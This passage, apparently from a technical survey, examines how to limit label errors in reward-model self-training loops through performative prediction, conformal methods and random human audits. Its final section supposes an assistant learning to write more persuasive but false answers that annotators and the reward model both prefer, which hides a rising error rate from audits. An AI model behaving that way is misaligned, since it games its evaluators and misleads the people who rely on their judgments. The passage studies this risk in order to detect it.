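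Without the factor, the method still relies on new mistakes resembling old ones. Choi constructs an example with 999 wrong calibration labels and a new batch of 2,000 labels, 80% of them wrong. In the batch, 1.5% of the wrong labels have higher confidence than any calibration label, and every correct label has very low confidence. The false discovery rate is then at least 82%, against a target of 10%. A real reward model is unlikely to be this bad, but the example shows that a few new, confident mistakes can push the rate far above the target.

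Choi also considers adding old labels to a small random sample of new ones. If the old mistakes are representative, the combined set can help the method accept more labels. Choi derives a correction that keeps the error within the target even if they aren't, but the corrected method never accepts a label that the new sample alone would have rejected.

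## Thresholds for a loop that changes its own data

Weighting methods correct old calibration labels for a change in the data that has already happened. In a self-training loop, the threshold helps cause the change because it determines which labels the next model trains on. Two recent methods account for this effect, but both need a limit on how much the threshold can change the data, and nobody seems to have measured one for reward models. Adaptive conformal inference, an older method, needs no such limit, but it requires a steady supply of true labels and controls only the average error over time.

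### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a rule θ. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data it causes, so that retraining on those data returns the same rule.

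In the following invented example, the rule is a confidence threshold and the developer wants at most 10% errors among accepted labels. A looser threshold lets in more wrong labels. These make the next model worse, so it needs a stricter threshold to meet the same target. Suppose a model trained on labels accepted at 0.75 needs a threshold of 0.90, and each 0.01 added to the old threshold lowers that requirement by 0.005:

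next threshold = 0.90 − 0.5 × (current threshold − 0.75).

| Round | Threshold used | Threshold the next model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 0.863 | 0.844 |

At the fixed point the two thresholds are equal, so θ = 0.90 − 0.5 × (θ − 0.75). This gives 1.5θ = 1.275 and θ = 0.85. This is the loosest threshold the developer could reuse in every round, because any lower threshold is too loose for the model it produces. Higher thresholds are stricter than the next model requires.

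Each round halves the distance to 0.85 because the feedback has a strength of 0.5. With a strength of 1.2, the distance would grow instead, and a developer who started at 0.80 would move to 0.91, then 0.78, then 0.94. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1,

where sensitivity is how far the data move per unit change in the model's parameters, smoothness limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and curvature is how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover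 reward models.

The framework also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data. In self-training, the next model depends on which model supplied the labels as well as on the threshold, so a threshold of 0.85 could have different effects in rounds two and five. The feedback could even go in the opposite direction, since a very strict threshold may leave too few labels to train a good model.

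A developer could try to estimate the strength of the feedback from the loop itself. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two successive retrainings are enough when outcomes depend linearly on the deployed predictions. The same arithmetic works for the thresholds above. The first change is +0.150 and the second is −0.075, so the ratio is −0.5 and the fixed point is 0.75 + 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.85. But measured thresholds contain sampling error. If the third threshold were measured as 0.850 instead of 0.825, the estimated strength would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the estimated fixed point would rise to 0.8625. Hardt also shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if its strength varies over time, which seems likely when the reward model and the assistant both keep changing.

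Keeping human labels in the training data should weaken the feedback. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the feedback shrinks in proportion to the share of the data that doesn't react to the model. If a quarter of the data were human labels that the loop couldn't affect, a feedback strength of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is low enough for retraining to converge.

### Performative Risk Control

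In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for the loosest threshold that keeps the loss within a limit α on the data that results from using that threshold. The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter, and it must be zero at the strictest setting. Selective error, the share of accepted pairs that are wrong, can increase as the threshold becomes stricter, so a developer would have to limit the share of all pairs that are both accepted and wrong.

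Their main assumption is that moving the threshold from λ₁ to λ₂ shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ × |λ₁ − λ₂|. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. So the average loss at any fixed cut-off changes by at most this amount. If γ is 0.1, the change in the data from loosening the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the average loss.

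The procedure starts strict and loosens gradually:

1. Begin with a threshold that accepts nothing.
2. Collect human-labelled examples from the data that the current threshold causes.
3. For each looser candidate, add up the observed loss, a margin for sampling error, and a guard of τ × (current threshold − candidate). The constant τ must be at least γ.
4. Move to the loosest candidate whose total is at most α.
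5. Repeat until the threshold moves by less than a preset minimum.

In the running example, 2.1% of all calibration pairs were accepted and wrong at a threshold of 0.90. Suppose the developer currently uses 0.95, sets α to 4% and has a sampling margin of 1 point. With τ = 0.1, the guard is 0.5 points. The error rate, margin and guard then add up to 3.6%, which is below α, so the developer can lower the threshold to 0.90. With τ = 0.5, the guard is 2.5 points and the total is 5.6%, which exceeds α, so the developer has to lower the threshold by less.

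The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the procedure uses keeps the loss at or below α, and the final loss falls short of α by at most a chosen slack. The first part holds because loosening the threshold changes the data, which raises the loss by at most γ times the size of the step. The guard already includes a margin of τ times the step, which is at least as large. The procedure divides δ among the rounds, so the chance of any sampling failure is at most δ.

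Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulation built from real credit records. A system automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is low enough. The loss, which corresponds to "accepted and wrong", is the share of all applicants who are approved and then fall seriously behind on payments. Applicants react to the threshold by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that is enough to be approved. With 2,000 labelled examples per round, a limit of 30% and a slack of 8.2 points, almost no run ended outside the intended range when τ was 1 or 2.

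They could calculate that γ was at most 1.38 only because they had written the rule for how applicants react. Even this figure was cautious, since the failure rate rose above the permitted 10% only when τ was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. For real applications, they suggest using domain knowledge to estimate the likely size of γ and choosing a large enough τ.

For a reward model, a developer could estimate γ by training one model on labels accepted at 0.95 and another on labels accepted at 0.90, then measuring both at the same cut-off on the new pairs that each loop produces. Suppose 2.5% of pairs are accepted and wrong for the first model and 3.0% for the second. Dividing the difference of 0.5 points by the threshold step of 0.05 gives an estimated γ of 0.1. With 2,000 labelled pairs per model, however, the difference has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 1 point, so γ could be as high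 as 0.3. The two samples would cost about $5,200 at Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per label, and they would compare only two thresholds, while the theorem needs a limit that holds for any two.

A very large τ would be safe but expensive. Suppose the slack exceeds twice the sampling margin by 2 points and the threshold can range from 0.5 to 1. The procedure then needs at most 5 rounds with τ = 0.1 and at most 50 with τ = 1. At 2,000 labels per round, the worst-case cost rises from $13,000 to $130,000. Removing the wrong labels barely changed ConsistRM's benchmark scores, which gives some reason to hope that γ is small, but that was a single system with scattered errors.

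### Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask for prediction sets that have the promised coverage once a loop has settled. They assume that

total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L × distance between models f and g.

The method retrains the model until it is close to a stable one, deploys it, collects a new calibration set and runs split conformal prediction. If the final model is within a distance ε of the stable one, coverage on the stable model's data is at least 1 − α − Lε. This is because the new calibration set gives 1 − α coverage on the final model's own data, and by the total variation bound, switching to the stable model's data lowers coverage by at most Lε. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage on the stable model's data is at least 88%.

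The "price of performativity" is the factor by which feedback multiplies the number of labels needed to get within a given distance of the coverage target:

price = 1 / (1 − L)².

Suppose the chance of a positive outcome is a + Lθ, where θ is the model's prediction. A stable model predicts the true chance, so θ = a + Lθ, which gives θ = a / (1 − L). A small error in measuring a therefore produces an error in the stable θ that is 1 / (1 − L) times as large. To keep θ equally accurate, the developer has to measure a more precisely by the same factor, which multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 / (1 − L)². Ignoring constants and logarithms, a job that takes 1,000 labels without feedback would need about 4,000 at L = 0.5 and 100,000 at L = 0.9. At $1.30 per label, the job would cost $1,300 without feedback, $5,200 at L = 0.5 and $130,000 at L = 0.9.

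When L is 1 or more, provably no method can guarantee coverage for every such loop without sometimes including every label. For example, suppose the chance of a positive outcome is the model's prediction plus 0.01 percentage points in one world and minus 0.01 percentage points in another. A thousand labels aren't enough to tell these worlds apart reliably. Yet the loop drifts towards almost all positive outcomes in the first and almost all negative outcomes in the second, so the correct single-label sets are opposites. This is less alarming for reward models, because people's judgement of a given pair doesn't follow the model's prediction. The loop mostly changes which pairs appear.

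In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of samples needed to get within 2 points of the coverage target grew roughly in line with the formula. In a credit-scoring test with simulated reactions, calibrating on old data gave coverage well below 90% when the reactions were strong. The new method kept coverage close to 90% but gave wider intervals. Mahrous and Di Pietro did not test language models or self-training.

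They recommend estimating L from pilot deployments, which would be harder than estimating γ. Performative Risk Control needs a limit only on how the losses shift, whereas L has to cover shifts in the whole data distribution, measured by total variation distance. That distance is close to 1 for two assistants' long responses. L also depends on how one measures the distance between models. Doubling every distance halves L without changing the loop, so the boundary at L = 1 is meaningful only if the distance has a natural scale. It has one in the proof, where the model is a single probability, but there is no obvious natural scale for reward models with billions of parameters. One version of their method avoids this problem by also using the smoothness and curvature of the loss, but neural networks lack the curvature it requires.

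The method also retrains on true outcomes in every round. With 10,000 labels and L = 0.5, the simpler of its two algorithms runs 14 rounds of retraining with 666 labels each and uses another 666 for the final calibration. Self-training is meant to avoid most of that labelling. If the model trained on its own labels instead, the transfer result would still hold for a final model close to a stable one, but the proof that retraining reaches such a model would no longer hold.

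### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to predict how the data will react. Their method adjusts the threshold after each observed label. It keeps a working error level, αₜ, and uses it to form a prediction set for the next example. Once the true label arrives, it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + step × (α − miss),

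where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel out one miss.

After T examples, the share of misses satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + step) / (step × T).

The proof adds up the updates to show that the working level changes by a total of step × (αT − number of misses). If the level falls below 0, the sets include every label, so the next example can't be a miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the sets are empty, so the next example must be a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −step and 1 + step, which limits how much the number of misses can differ from αT.

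This argument holds for any sequence of examples, including one that changes in response to the threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know γ or L. In tests on stock prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over recent windows, while with a fixed level, coverage fell well below that when conditions changed.

Pseudo-labeling still needs a limit on errors among accepted labels, which coverage does not provide. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) show that with two classes, adaptive conformal inference can be wrong on far more than 10% of single-label sets. Their version updates the threshold only when it accepts a label, and it limits the long-run share of accepted labels that are wrong, again for any sequence.

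This version needs the true label for every accepted pair, which makes the pseudo-label redundant. A developer could instead have annotators check a random sample of the accepted labels and update the threshold only on those. The bound would then cover the checked labels, and unchecked labels accepted at the same threshold should have a similar error rate. The table shows how far the average error rate could be from a 10% target under Gibbs and Candès's bound, starting from α₁ = 0.1. Humbert and colleagues' bound has a different form, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many checks are needed.

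| Labels checked | Step of 0.005 | Step of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No useful limit | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

A larger step tightens the bound sooner but makes the threshold swing more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 because it gave fairly steady levels while still adapting. They note that their method assumes each label arrives before the next decision, and they leave delayed labels and large batches to future work. Self-training fits this assumption poorly because it usually accepts thousands of labels at once. If the developer updated the threshold only once per round, T would be the number of rounds, and the bound would be useless for a loop like SSRM, which runs for three rounds.

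The checks also have to continue for as long as the loop runs. If they stop, the threshold stops changing, and nothing limits the error on labels accepted afterwards.

The guarantee covers only the average, so individual rounds can be much worse. If nine rounds of equal size have 5% wrong labels and a tenth has 55%, the average is exactly 10%. Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical error at a single step, but only under extra assumptions, including that the data change slowly. When forecasts are separate, a bad period ends once the threshold has adjusted, but in self-training the next model learns from the wrong labels. More accurate labels in later rounds can bring the average back to 10% without undoing what the model learned.

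## Drawing fresh human labels in every round

A fresh random sample of human labels restores the guarantee without any assumption about how the data have shifted. In each round, the developer first fixes the model and the batch, then picks pairs from that batch at random for annotators to label. The guarantee then holds for that batch, no matter how the model or the pairs were produced. Each round needs new human labels, but the minimum can be as low as 80 and doesn't grow with batch size.

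### Why a random draw is enough

If the developer draws from the whole batch before setting a threshold, the sample is a new calibration set, and the procedures for certifying one batch apply again. If the developer has already chosen a threshold, an audit, which draws only from the accepted labels, requires fewer human labels. In the running example, only 100 of 1,000 pairs drawn from the whole batch score above a threshold of 0.98, whereas all 1,000 pairs drawn in an audit would.

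The proof for an audit treats everything before the draw as fixed:

1. Let H be the full history up to the draw, including the model, the batch, the threshold and all earlier human labels. Imagine that each of the R accepted pairs already has the label an annotator would give it. The number of wrong labels, V, is then fixed but unknown.
2. Given H, only the draw is random. If the developer picks n accepted pairs at random, the probability of finding no errors is at most (1 − V/R)^n.
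3. If more than 5% of the labels are wrong and n is 59, that probability is below 0.95^59, or 4.9%.
4. This is true for every possible H, so it is also true on average over all histories.

An audit of 59 labels without an error therefore supports "at most 5% wrong" at 95% confidence. If the audit finds errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces the formula in step 2. (The binomial calculation is exact if the developer draws with replacement.)

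No step requires the new pairs to resemble the old ones. In the earlier example of a model that had memorised its own labels, 6% of 3,500 labels were wrong, but a calibration set outside the pool gave an upper bound of 2.5% on the error rate. An audit of 59 of those 3,500 labels would find at least one error 97% of the time, however confident the model had become.

Candès and colleagues use the same kind of randomness for PAC labels and compare their method to risk-limiting audits, in which election officials check a reported result against randomly chosen ballots. As in an election, the limit applies to the actual share of errors in this batch, not to an underlying rate.

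### What can invalidate an audit

The auditor must draw pairs at random and count every pair drawn, including those an annotator skips. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, discarded pairs when an annotator could not decide between the responses. That is reasonable when collecting training data, but in an audit it would remove the pairs where the model is most likely to be wrong. An auditor should pass skipped pairs to another annotator or count them as errors.

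The annotators must also judge independently of the model. They shouldn't see its label or its confidence, and the two responses should appear in random order. Liu and colleagues let annotators consult language-model assistants but required people to make the final judgement. An assistant that shares the reward model's mistakes can still lead the annotator to the same wrong answer.

Finally, the developer can't use the drawn labels to change what they certify. Raising the threshold after seeing the errors, then calculating a bound from the same labels, amounts to testing several thresholds. Extending a failed audit causes a similar problem. Suppose a batch passes if 80 labels reveal no errors, or if they reveal one error and another 39 labels reveal none. A batch with 5% errors would pass the first test 1.7% of the time, but would pass under the combined rule 2.6% of the time. *Time-uniform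 conformal and PAC prediction* (2026) develops prediction sets that stay valid when the number of labels isn't fixed in advance, but for audits it's simpler to fix the number.

Once the round is over, its labels become part of the history. The developer can train on them or use them to choose the next threshold, because the next audit will draw new pairs.

### Combining guarantees over rounds

High-probability limits combine easily. If each of three audits fails with probability at most δ/3, all three limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the rounds depend on each other. If every batch has at most 5% wrong labels, so does the merged dataset.

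The developer has to choose the maximum number of rounds in advance but can stop early. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes, for a related kind of bound, that dividing δ among planned checkpoints is valid but conservative and doesn't cover an unlimited training run. For an open-ended loop, the developer could give round t a share of δ / (t(t + 1)), since these shares add up to at most δ. With δ at 5%, an audit that finds no errors would then need at least 72 labels in round one, 107 in round three and 151 in round ten.

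FLR limits combine less well. If each round has a fresh calibration set and an FLR of at most 10% given everything before it, the expected average of the rounds' error shares is also at most 10%. But the FLR of the merged dataset can be higher. Suppose each of three rounds independently accepts nothing 90% of the time and otherwise accepts only wrong labels. Each round's FLR is 10%. At least one round accepts labels about 27% of the time, and every label in the merged dataset is then wrong, so the merged dataset's FLR is about 27%.

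*The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows this problem in simulations. When the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was run at 5% on successive batches, the overall false discovery rate could be far above 5%. The paper's solution adjusts each batch's target according to the number of discoveries so far. The main theorem for this method requires independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. Another version allows positively dependent p-values within a batch but still requires independence between batches.

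A cruder method, which works for any loop, is to divide the target FLR among the rounds. Each round's wrong labels make up no larger a share of the merged dataset than of their own batch, so the merged FLR is at most the sum of the rounds' FLRs. Three rounds with a target of 3.3% each therefore keep the merged FLR at or below 10%.

### How many labels an audit needs

The table shows the smallest audit that supports "at most 5% wrong" for each number of errors found. The last column splits a δ of 5% equally over three rounds.

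| Errors found | One round | Each of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 80 |
| 1 | 93 | 119 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 184 |

Testing several thresholds on the same audit also raises the number of labels required. With a Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds in each of three rounds, a threshold needs at least 125 error-free labels above it to pass, up from 80. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this correction.

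The minimum audit is usually a poor plan, because good batches often fail it. A batch with 2% of its labels wrong has only a 20% chance of passing an audit of 80 labels that allows no errors. The same batch has about an 82% chance of passing an audit of 400 that allows up to ten.

### A three-round procedure

Audits are more efficient on large batches, because 400 human labels can certify a batch of 10,000 accepted labels as well as they can certify a batch of 1,000. The following plan uses 100,000 new pairs per round, and we assume that the reward model's confidence is above 0.98 for about a tenth of them.

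1. Before starting, fix the number of rounds (three), the target (5%), δ (5%, split equally), the audit size (400) and the pass mark (ten errors). Label 1,000 random pairs from the first batch to choose a starting threshold.
2. Freeze the reward model, label the batch and apply the threshold. The list of accepted labels is now final.
3. Draw 400 accepted pairs at random and send them to annotators without the model's labels.
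4. If annotators disagree with ten labels or fewer, keep the batch. Otherwise, discard its pseudo-labels.
5. Replace the model's labels on the audited pairs with the human ones. Retrain on the human labels and on every batch that passed.
6. Generate new pairs, choose a threshold using anything learned so far, and repeat from step 2 until the third round is complete.

The three audits need 1,200 labels, which cost $1,560 at Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per label. The initial sample adds $1,300, for a total of $2,860. If all three batches pass, the developer has about 30,000 accepted labels, which would have cost $39,000 to collect by hand. The smallest possible audits would need only 240 labels across the three rounds, at $312, but would probably reject good batches.

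After a failed audit, a developer may want to try again with a stricter threshold. The second attempt needs a new random draw and its own share of δ. Planning for two attempts per round means dividing δ by six, so an audit that finds no errors needs at least 94 labels to pass instead of 80.

### Systems that send selected pairs to people

Recent systems use most of their human labels on pairs the model is likely to get wrong. Liu and colleagues did this over eight rounds. In each round, they found the human-labelled pairs that the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence, retrieved similar pairs, and had language models label those with human-labelled examples in the prompt. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final 26 million. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, the average benchmark score was 83.0 with human guidance and about 74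 without it.

They also ran something close to an audit, in which people checked a random sample of the pairs that the final filter had kept automatically. People agreed with 86% of the labels, compared with 69% when one of the team's older reward models did the filtering. The team doesn't give the sample size, which strongly affects the upper bound on the error rate. With 100 pairs, 14 errors would give a bound of about 21%, and with 1,000 pairs, 140 errors would give about 16%.

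*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on labels from GPT-4o. The method keeps a pair's label if the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and flips it without human review if the reward model strongly disagrees. People label some of the doubtful pairs in between. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of 161,000 pairs (about 9,700) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, labels for 7% of 93,000 pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when pairs were chosen at random on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR.

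These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The "human" labels came from the original datasets, after a reward model had flipped 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. The target therefore partly reflected another reward model's predictions, which should be easier for a reward model to learn.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose pairs to label according to whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. Their method estimates the error of each AI label and gives extra weight to people who are poorly served so far or belong to a priority group. Assistants trained with true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. These training tests used synthetic preferences, so no person labelled anything during the experiment.

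None of these systems has a proven limit on the errors that remain. The pairs they send to people are deliberately unrepresentative, so the error rate among them can't be used to estimate how many of the other labels are wrong. Random audits would require few extra human labels. Three audits of 400 pairs each would equal about 12% of the human labels that *RLTHF* used on HH-RLHF.

### Auditing or training

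Audit labels do little to improve the model directly. If 2% of the accepted labels are wrong, auditing 400 of them corrects about eight. In the running example, the model is wrong on 38% of pairs with confidence below 0.70, so 400 human labels there would correct about 150 of its answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise treats near-ties as the most informative pairs to label.

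The evidence is mixed on whether selecting training pairs deliberately works better than choosing them at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found that a tournament-style method, which picks the comparisons expected to be most informative, clearly beat random pairs when the labelling budget was small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random selection when training assistants of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences labelled by other models. Selection also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long.

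Oh and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about near-ties than it may seem, because their method first picks the prompts on which the assistant's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, where the assistant's preference is clearest. Their random pairs came from everything the assistant had just written, whereas an audit draws only from confident labels, so an audit's pairs are probably less useful for training.

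With only a few hundred human labels and one planned round, it is probably better to train on the labels than to use them for an audit, particularly if moderate label error does little harm, as Liang and colleagues found for ConsistRM. Audits become worthwhile when the loop will run for several rounds, when accepted labels greatly outnumber human ones, or when someone outside the team needs a proven limit. An audit is useful only if the developer will discard a batch that fails it. With a budget of several thousand labels, the developer can do both, since auditing with 400 labels per round leaves most of the budget for training.

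### Warning signs

The most serious sign is an acceptance rate that rises while audited accuracy falls. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems using the majority answer as the label. The accuracy of those labels kept falling before test performance collapsed, and performance stayed stable when the researchers kept the wrong labels out of training. A developer who sees this sign should stop adding pseudo-labels, return to the last model whose batch passed, and use the next human labels for training. One audit can easily miss a small decline. With 400 labels per round, a rise from 8 errors to 16 could still be chance, so the trend over several rounds matters more.

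Correcting labels at random may not be enough to keep such a loop from failing. In the same experiments, training still collapsed when a limited number of true answers went to randomly chosen problems, but not when they went to the problems where a correction would change the training signal most. Finding those problems exactly requires knowing the answers, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict which problems they were. With true answers for 20% of problems, this method did consistently better than training without any true answers.

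If the accepted set is empty, the developer can buy human labels for pairs that are hard for the model, retrain, and try again with a new batch. If the set is not empty but is smaller than the planned audit, annotators can label all of it.

Errors may also cluster in one group. Suppose an audit of 400 pairs finds eight errors, six of them among the 40 medical pairs. The batch passes, but the observed error rate on medical questions is 15%. Medical pairs should have their own threshold and audit from the next round on. The developer can drop them from the current round, but this slightly weakens the guarantee. If they make up a tenth of the accepted labels, the remaining 90% could still contain every permitted error, so the limit on the error rate rises from 5% to 5% / 0.9 ≈ 5.6%.

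The last sign is that annotators agree with each other less on new responses. The developer can detect this only if two people label some of the same pairs in every round. If agreement falls from 80% to 70% and the annotators err independently, each one's error rate has risen from about 11% to 18%, and even a perfect model would seem to get worse when scored against their labels. Clearer instructions or using the majority label from three annotators can help.

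### When people cannot judge the responses

An audit measures agreement with annotators, which is a poor substitute for correctness when annotators can't tell which response is right. Liu and colleagues found some pairs hard to judge without specialist knowledge. When people relabelled the team's verified data without language-model assistance, they matched the original labels on only 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language-model answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so missed factual errors.

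In a training loop, this problem can grow while the audit results stay the same. Suppose an audit finds errors in 2% of the labels, but on another 7.5% the annotators and the reward model both prefer a persuasive but false answer. If the assistant learns to write twice as many such answers, the audited error rate stays at 2% while the true rate rises from 9.5% to 17%.

Better tools help annotators but make them somewhat less independent. In one round of Liu and colleagues' work, human labelling raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators had no extra help, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines, language models and notes on what a good answer should contain. For an audit, the language models should at least come from a different model family than the reward model, and annotators should check claims against outside sources.

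A developer can also test the annotators by mixing in pairs where one response contains a planted error. If the annotators prefer the flawed response in 15 of 50 pairs, they are missing about 30% of planted errors. The errors that an assistant learns to make under training may be harder to spot, so annotators probably miss more of those.

Experts are more affordable for audits than for training data because the audit can stay the same size as the batch grows. If an expert label cost $50, an audit of 80 labels would cost $4,000, whether it covered 10,000 accepted labels or a million. For code and mathematics, tests or checked proofs can sometimes replace the annotator. Where neither experts nor tests can settle which response is better, a larger audit only gives a more precise estimate of how often the accepted labels agree with people's judgments.
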